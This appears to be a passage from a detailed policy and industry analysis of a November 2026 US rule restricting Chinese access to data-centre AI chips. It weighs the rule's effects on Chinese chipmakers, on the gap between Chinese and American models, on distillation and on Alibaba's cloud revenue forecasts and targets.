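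Investors were not convinced, and on 25 November shares in Biren, Iluvatar and MetaX fell to their lowest since listing, before recovering slightly. Investors may have feared that the companies depended more on foreign foundries than they admitted. But even a designer that uses only Chinese factories has reason to worry, because any rival that loses TSMC or Samsung will want the same capacity at SMIC.

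T-Head should be fairly safe from the provision itself if SMIC already makes its chips. It could still suffer from the longer queue, though Alibaba is a large and well-funded customer. An analyst told Yicai Global that even chip designers with plenty of orders might have to reconsider when they could get manufacturing capacity and how much.

### Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia

Both the US and Chinese governments are keeping Nvidia's chips out of China. Chinese regulators began discouraging companies from buying the H20 in 2024. In 2025 they questioned Nvidia about the chip's security, told large internet companies to stop ordering another Nvidia model, and barred foreign AI chips from data centres built with state money. In 2026 they held back import approvals for the H200 for months after the US government began licensing it.

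Chinese companies would have bought far more Nvidia chips if the US and Chinese governments had let them. By January 2026 they had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, nearly three times as many as Nvidia had in stock, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The Next Web's *Alibaba unveils the Zhenwu M890 as China’s NVIDIA alternative push hardens* reports that they were also buying more Chinese chips throughout the first half of the year. They surely did so partly because of pressure from Beijing and partly to protect themselves against another change in US policy.

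China also subsidises its own chip industry. Its third national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan, and local governments have cut electricity bills for data centres that use Chinese chips. The cheaper power makes up for some of the inefficiency of chips made with SMIC's processes. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Beijing was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers. This gives those suppliers customers to learn from, but it may slow the foundries at first if the Chinese machines are worse.

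On 17 November, the day after the rule's release, China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures if Washington acted unilaterally. It did not specify any, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). A Foreign Ministry spokesman said China would "do what is necessary" to protect its rights. Beijing has also called the rule "economic coercion", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*.

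It is hard to tell from these statements what Beijing will do. It had also criticised the US guidance of May 2026, even though lawyers considered that more of a clarification than a new restriction (Liu, 2026, *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*). Beijing may have shown restraint because China was about to host APEC leaders in Shenzhen.

Beijing has ways to retaliate. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, but suspended them after a deal with Trump. Refusing Nvidia's chips would be a weak response this time, because Nvidia has already stopped shipping them.

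### The claim that restrictions speed up China's chip industry

Critics say the controls will make China self-sufficient sooner. Lau made a milder version of this argument on Tencent's earnings call, supporting his long-run prediction by saying the domestic industry was "progressing very fast".

There is a sound economic argument that the curbs speed up Chinese chipmaking. A new chip is usually worse than Nvidia's and needs different software, so a company that can buy Nvidia's has little reason to spend months adapting its models. If it can't, it has to do that work, and the chipmaker gets revenue, bug reports and a reason to expand. More orders can also improve yields, because manufacturers learn by producing. Meituan showed that engineers can adapt when they have to by training LongCat-2.0 on Chinese chips.

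The counterargument is that Chinese chipmakers already had more customers than they could serve. They raised prices by up to half in a year when memory supply was limiting production. Under those conditions, more customers mostly push prices up further. In *ChinaTalk's AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that AI chips differ from the other industries in which China has replaced foreign suppliers.

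Cambricon's sales are a useful test because it sells little besides AI chips. Washington restricted Nvidia's best chips in October 2022 and put Cambricon on the Entity List that December, which cut it off from TSMC. Its revenue fell slightly, from 729 million yuan in 2022 to 709 million in 2023. In the first nine months of 2024, after Washington tightened the rules again, revenue was 185 million. It then jumped to 989 million in the last quarter of 2024 and 1.1 billion in the first quarter of 2025.

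Cambricon's sales rose sharply about two years after the first controls and before Washington stopped the H20 in April 2025. The delay would make sense if Cambricon needed that time to redesign its chips for a Chinese foundry. But the rise also came soon after Beijing began discouraging H20 purchases, and during a boom in demand for AI. The figures are consistent with a slow benefit from the controls and rule out a quick one, but we can't tell from them how much of the rise was due to Washington and how much to Beijing.

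Huawei's early growth showed that it could design and sell AI chips, but it is weaker evidence that China could make them. Many of the Ascend chips Huawei sold in 2024 and 2025 contained dies made by Taiwan's TSMC. By some estimates, TSMC made more than two million of these dies before discovering in 2024 that Huawei was the real customer.

More recent figures show Chinese chips gaining share in a shrinking market. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, put their share above half in July. By late November it was above 60%, according to 中金在线's *AI芯片行业：国产化率升至逾60%推理成需求主引擎* (2026). The same article cites the research firm IDC's count of 991,000 GPU accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, about 26% fewer than a year earlier. That is a drop of roughly 350,000 chips, despite very strong demand. The count may leave out Huawei's and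 Cambricon's chips, which analysts often class separately from GPUs, and each newer chip does more work. Even so, the drop suggests that Chinese makers did not fully replace the lost foreign chips.

CXMT is the critics' best evidence. Its HBM3E is slower than SK Hynix's and will probably cost more, so few Chinese chipmakers would want it if they could buy freely from SK Hynix. The December 2024 controls gave CXMT a market for its HBM3E, and it decided to start production at a yield that would normally be far too low.

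The controls explain only part of CXMT's progress. CXMT began developing HBM3E as early as 2024, possibly before Washington restricted HBM. Its money to expand came largely from a worldwide memory shortage that sharply increased its profits, according to *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage* (Wang, 2026). US controls on equipment have also held CXMT back (Hess, 2026, *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*). Two years after the HBM controls, Chinese chipmakers are still short of memory.

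The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Restrictions on HBM probably mean that China will be able to make its own sooner, but can make fewer AI chips until then. In 2026, China seems to have become more self-sufficient while falling further behind in computing power.

US restrictions on finished chips give Chinese designers more customers, but restrictions on equipment, memory or foreign foundries limit how many chips they can deliver. The November rule includes both kinds. IFP estimated in October that overseas rentals could account for about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Beijing had done much less to discourage renting Nvidia chips abroad than buying them, so blocking those rentals should create some new demand for Chinese chips, especially for training, where they have had the fewest customers.

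That demand should help T-Head and Huawei improve their training software within months, because software needs no new factory. The demand is unlikely to produce many more chips in 2027, because SMIC and CXMT already had strong reasons to expand before the rule, and a new production line takes a year or more to build and equip. T-Head announced the V900's first-quarter date on 22 September, eight weeks before the rule (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese company unveils new-generation AI chip*), so the rule cannot explain the hurry. If the critics are right about the November rule, the effect on output should appear in 2028 or later, by which time Alibaba and Tencent will have had to train several generations of models on whatever chips they could get.

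## What slower training does to Chinese models and cloud sales

How long a training run takes follows from a short formula:

training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

The November rule reduces the number of chips. If a company replaces rented Nvidia chips with Chinese ones, it also gets lower peak speed and utilisation, and the losses multiply together. The table shows an illustrative run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations, about twice the estimate for Kimi K3's pre-training.

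| Chips | Peak operations a second per chip | Utilisation | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | 10¹⁵ | 35% | About 83 days |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁵ | 35% | About 165 days |
| 20,000 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 25% | About 231 days |

The chips in the first two rows are about as fast as an H200. In the third row the developer has as many chips as in the first, but they are slower, so the run takes 2.8 times as long. The developer would need 56,000 of them to finish in 83 days.

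A developer can also keep to its schedule by training a smaller model. Half the chips can do 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 83 days. If the developer cuts parameters and training data in the same proportion, as is usual, each falls by about 29%. The model then comes out on time but is somewhat worse, so release dates alone will understate the effect of the shortage.

### What else needs the chips

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimated that the final run takes a fifth of a model's total computing. At that share, the whole project in the example needs 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would occupy the 20,000 faster chips for nearly 14 months, or 10,000 of them for 27 months. A developer can save time by skipping some experiments, but then it is more likely to discover a bad design choice halfway through an expensive run.

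Inference, or answering users' requests, uses the same chips as training. If it took up a third of the 20,000 faster chips, the 83-day training run would take 124 days. Alibaba's demand for inference is also about to rise. Wu said Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, would launch for Chinese users in December with Qwen built in, according to the 中财网 transcript. Alibaba Cloud also sells computing to other AI developers, some of whom use it for training.

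In November 2025, Alibaba said it would use scarce chips first to improve its foundation models and then for inference, allocating chips to customers according to their value, as Statementdog recorded. It expected the shortage to last two to three years. If Alibaba still follows that order, its cloud customers will feel the new shortage before the Qwen team does.

Chinese developers could ease the conflict by training in China and running inference abroad. SemiAnalysis thinks this shift is possible, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The rule's threshold leaves developers some room to do this, but every large training run would then depend on the chips a company has in China.

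### How far Chinese models trail American ones

The best recent estimate of the gap, from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), compares open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with proprietary ones. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka took each open model's score on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time, then looked for the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had scored at least as well.

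On 3 December the leading open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, and the best proprietary model was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368. The American company Anthropic had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier with Claude Fable 5.1.

The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the model's parameters on 4 November. It grew to 93 days over the next 29 because this method adds a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Moonshot had been selling access to K3.1 Pro since 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1 reached the same score. Those 52 days are arguably the fairest measure of how far behind Moonshot was, though American companies may have had better models that they hadn't released.

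Epoch AI found a longer gap in cybersecurity. Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of Epoch's capabilities index that combines only cybersecurity tests. The best open model in October was GLM-5.3, from Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad. (Epoch had already tested GLM-5.3 by then, so the release that Global Times dated to November was probably an update.)

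GLM-5.3 scored 160. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 scored 162 in April, which puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The leading American models had reached 171 by October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

Estimates of the gap vary from three months to six or seven partly because the tests cover different subjects. In May, Epoch AI put the average gap in general capability at four months. Britain's AI Security Institute found gaps of four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Future cybersecurity comparisons may be harder to interpret because Moonshot deliberately weakened K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before releasing it (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A low score could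 reflect caution rather than a lack of computing power.

The measured gap also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten on the private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so three months may understate how far behind the Chinese models are.

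The gap can also change quickly. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot's model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index at launch, second only to Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. By early December it trailed the best proprietary models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). American companies had released stronger models in the meantime, including Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Anyone who compared the two countries only in October and December might blame the November rule for a change that had mostly happened before it.

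Raschka's and Epoch's estimates cover models that developers trained before the rule, so they provide a baseline for measuring its effect later. They offer little information about Alibaba and Tencent specifically, because the models came from Moonshot and Zhipu.

### Why the gap could widen

Lau expected training to slow across China, and other developers besides Tencent may be running late. Wei Sun, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, told Bloomberg that US chip curbs were already delaying Chinese model development. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) relays a report from the same programme that Zhipu has also delayed its next model because of the restrictions.

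That report appeared on 27 November, eleven days after BIS released the rule and well before existing data centres had to stop serving Chinese tenants. The rule could have caused a delay that soon if Zhipu was counting on new clusters that never arrived. The delay could also have had other causes.

Sun expected the gap to widen over the next two years as American companies install more powerful Nvidia chips. Developers that do little besides AI, such as Zhipu and Moonshot, would face the most pressure. DeepSeek might cope better because it has focused on efficient software and hardware and has already used Huawei chips. Sun did not estimate in months how much the gap might grow.

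Suppose, as a rough estimate, that the effective computing behind the best American models grows tenfold a year, counting both extra chips and better algorithms. A developer with equally good algorithms but half the computing would be 3.6 months behind, the time it takes effective computing to double. With a tenth of the computing, it would be a year behind. If growth were only fivefold a year, half the computing would mean a gap of about five months.

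Rhodium Group expects strict enforcement to widen the American lead from sixfold to twelvefold, which on the tenfold assumption would add 3.6 months to the gap. It projects a 17-fold lead by 2030 if China struggles to expand chip production and a fivefold lead if China succeeds. Those leads correspond to gaps of about 15 months and eight months.

By the same arithmetic, today's sixfold American lead in computing implies a lag of more than nine months, which is longer than most of the measured gaps. But Rhodium's ratio covers all of each side's computing, and American companies use much of theirs to serve customers. Chinese developers may devote a larger share to training, or they may be making up for missing chips in other ways. They could stay closer than the calculation suggests, provided they can keep using those other ways.

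The calculation also assumes that a lead in computing doesn't help a developer extend that lead. It might, if AI models take over more of the work of building their successors. A developer with better models and more chips could then improve faster, making a gap of a few months harder to close. According to Rhodium, Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls make this argument, while Nvidia's Huang and others regard such self-improvement as another step in normal AI development. If Huang is right, a delay of a few months in 2027 matters much less.

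### How Chinese developers could keep up

Better algorithms reduce the total operations in the formula, so a method that reaches the same quality with half the operations makes up for losing half the chips. According to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), Moonshot attributed K3's improvement mainly to its own work on the model's architecture, including a more efficient way to process long texts and a new design for its experts.

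K3.1 Pro shows that a developer can improve a model substantially without another full training run. Maier reports that Moonshot built it on the same base as K3 but gave it much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. For a few weeks, it nearly matched the leading American models on Artificial Analysis's index. Weaker chips can also do part of the reinforcement learning.

Global Times also describes Chinese developers as competing less on model size and more on cost, post-training and making models work on domestic chips. That is a sensible response to a chip shortage, but American companies can use the same ideas. Moonshot publishes its models, so a competitor can study the architecture and apply it with many more chips. Better algorithms narrow the gap only while Chinese developers find them faster or use them better.

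New domestic chips could also help, but mostly later. Until the V900 is widely used, Alibaba will have to rely more on algorithms and the chips it already has. The gap therefore seems more likely than not to widen somewhat during 2027, though the change could easily be too small to distinguish from the usual variation between releases.

### Learning from American models' outputs

A developer can also save computing by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The stronger model has already done much of the compute-intensive search for good answers.

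Distillation takes very little computing. Suppose a developer collects a million answers of 10,000 tokens each and uses them to train a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. By the 6ND rule, one pass through the answers takes 6 × 10²¹ operations, which the 20,000 chips in the table's first row could do in about 15 minutes. At Claude Opus 5.5's price of $20 per million output tokens, the answers would cost $200,000. But a model can learn from so few examples only if it is already capable, so distillation shortens post-training and does not replace pre-training.

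On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, accused six Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The Next Web reported that the six included Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models.

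Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters. Moonshot replied more specifically that K3's leap in performance came from original architecture and that K3 was not a distilled copy of an existing model. A company could combine original architecture with distillation, using a better architecture to make pre-training cheaper and then an American model's answers to improve the result.

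Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason for the narrower gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Washington has an interest in the first account because it makes Chinese progress look copied and easier to stop.

American companies have since made distillation harder. The timing of Chinese releases is a weak test of whether this matters. 佘 writes that Chinese developers released only fast, cheap models between late July and K3.1 Pro's launch in October, and that many people took this as a sign that the developers depended on distillation. This slightly overstates the lull, since Tencent previewed Hy4 in late August. 佘 considers K3.1 Pro a direct counterexample, because Moonshot improved its model after Anthropic and others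 had strengthened their defences.

Neither inference is very convincing. Two or three quiet months between large training runs are not unusual, and Moonshot could have collected any outputs it used before the defences improved. But if distillation did contribute a lot, Chinese developers are losing it and the rented chips at the same time. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the two restrictions as a combined squeeze on tactics these companies have long relied on.

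### Alibaba's cloud forecast

Slower training affects cloud sales indirectly, through the quality of the models, while a chip shortage affects them immediately. According to Ganglani, Wu suggested that cloud revenue growth could slow to between 30% and 45% next year and recover to 50% or more by 2028. In the September quarter, AI and cloud revenue grew 53%, and the portion from outside customers grew 64%.

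*Alibaba Cloud* (Sean, 2026) attributes the slower forecast to chip supply, since the rule limits the foreign chips Alibaba can use before T-Head can supply enough of its own. Weak demand does not seem to be the cause, as Wu expected the world's demand for computing to exceed supply for several years.

Growth of 30% to 45% would still be fast. Cloud revenue grew 34% in the September quarter of 2025, according to Quartr's *Alibaba Group (BABA) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2025), and Alibaba Group (2026) reported 45% growth in external cloud revenue for the June quarter. Alibaba has since changed its segments, so the comparison is rough. Wu's forecast would return growth to about its level over the past year.

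The slowdown would cost Alibaba a moderate amount of revenue. If the September quarter's 61.0 billion yuan grew by 53% again, it would reach 93 billion a year later. Growth of 30% to 45% would bring it to between 79 and 88 billion, which is 5 to 14 billion less. Some of that loss might have occurred anyway, because growth of 53% gets harder to sustain as the business grows.

A cloud company that can't get more chips could make up for part of the shortfall by charging more for those it has, or by reserving them for the customers who pay best. Alibaba's cloud segment already earned 8.8 billion yuan in the September quarter, 121% more than a year earlier. But the company does not expect positive free cash flow until the second half of 2028, Sean reports, so its recovery in both cash flow and growth depends on the same chips.

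Falling behind in model quality would take longer to hurt Alibaba. AI products brought in 17.9 billion yuan, or 49% of the cloud business's recurring revenue from outside customers. Most of those customers are in China, where Alibaba's main rivals face the same restrictions. Qwen can therefore fall behind American models without necessarily losing customers to them.

Customers abroad have more choice. Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, which Willison notes is the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half that of Claude Opus 5.5. A developer can charge that much while its model is close to the best. If its model fell six months or more behind, it would probably have to cut the price, and with chips scarce it could not easily make up the lost revenue by selling more.

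### The 2030 goal and the 20-gigawatt target

Alibaba kept its goal of $100 billion in external cloud revenue in calendar 2030, with a profit margin above 20%. If AI products are 49% of external recurring revenue, that revenue totals about 36.5 billion yuan a quarter, or nearly $22 billion a year. It would have to grow about 48% a year to reach the goal.

If Alibaba grew 45% in one year, it would then need to grow about 49% a year until 2030 to meet its goal, or 55% a year if it grew only 30%. These figures assume a constant exchange rate and leave out non-recurring external revenue, which would make the goal somewhat easier to reach if counted. They only just fit Wu's forecast of 50% or more growth by 2028. A second slow year would put the goal out of reach unless growth then rose well above anything Wu has forecast.

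The goal therefore depends on T-Head. Wu said domestic computing power would become the main source of the cloud unit's revenue growth, Yicai Global reported. If that work is ahead of schedule, as he claimed, it would help explain why he kept the goal while lowering next year's forecast.

Wu was less firm about Alibaba's plan for 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2032. According to Sean, he told analysts that the company might lower the target because of the new US rules. All of China's data centres together now have about 24 gigawatts.

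Filling 20 gigawatts of capacity would take about 14 million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each, or 10 million B300s at about 2 kilowatts each. Even the lower number is at least five times what all Chinese chipmakers are likely to produce in 2026. Alibaba would use some of the capacity for ordinary servers, but it still could not fill most of the space unless Chinese output grew several times over or foreign chips became available again.

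Cutting the target would keep Alibaba from building halls it could not fill, and would not by itself conflict with the revenue goal, which is due two years earlier. Newer chips also do more work per kilowatt, so Alibaba could sell more computing from less capacity. But if it also cut its plans for 2029 and 2030, it would have to earn much more from each gigawatt to reach $100 billion.
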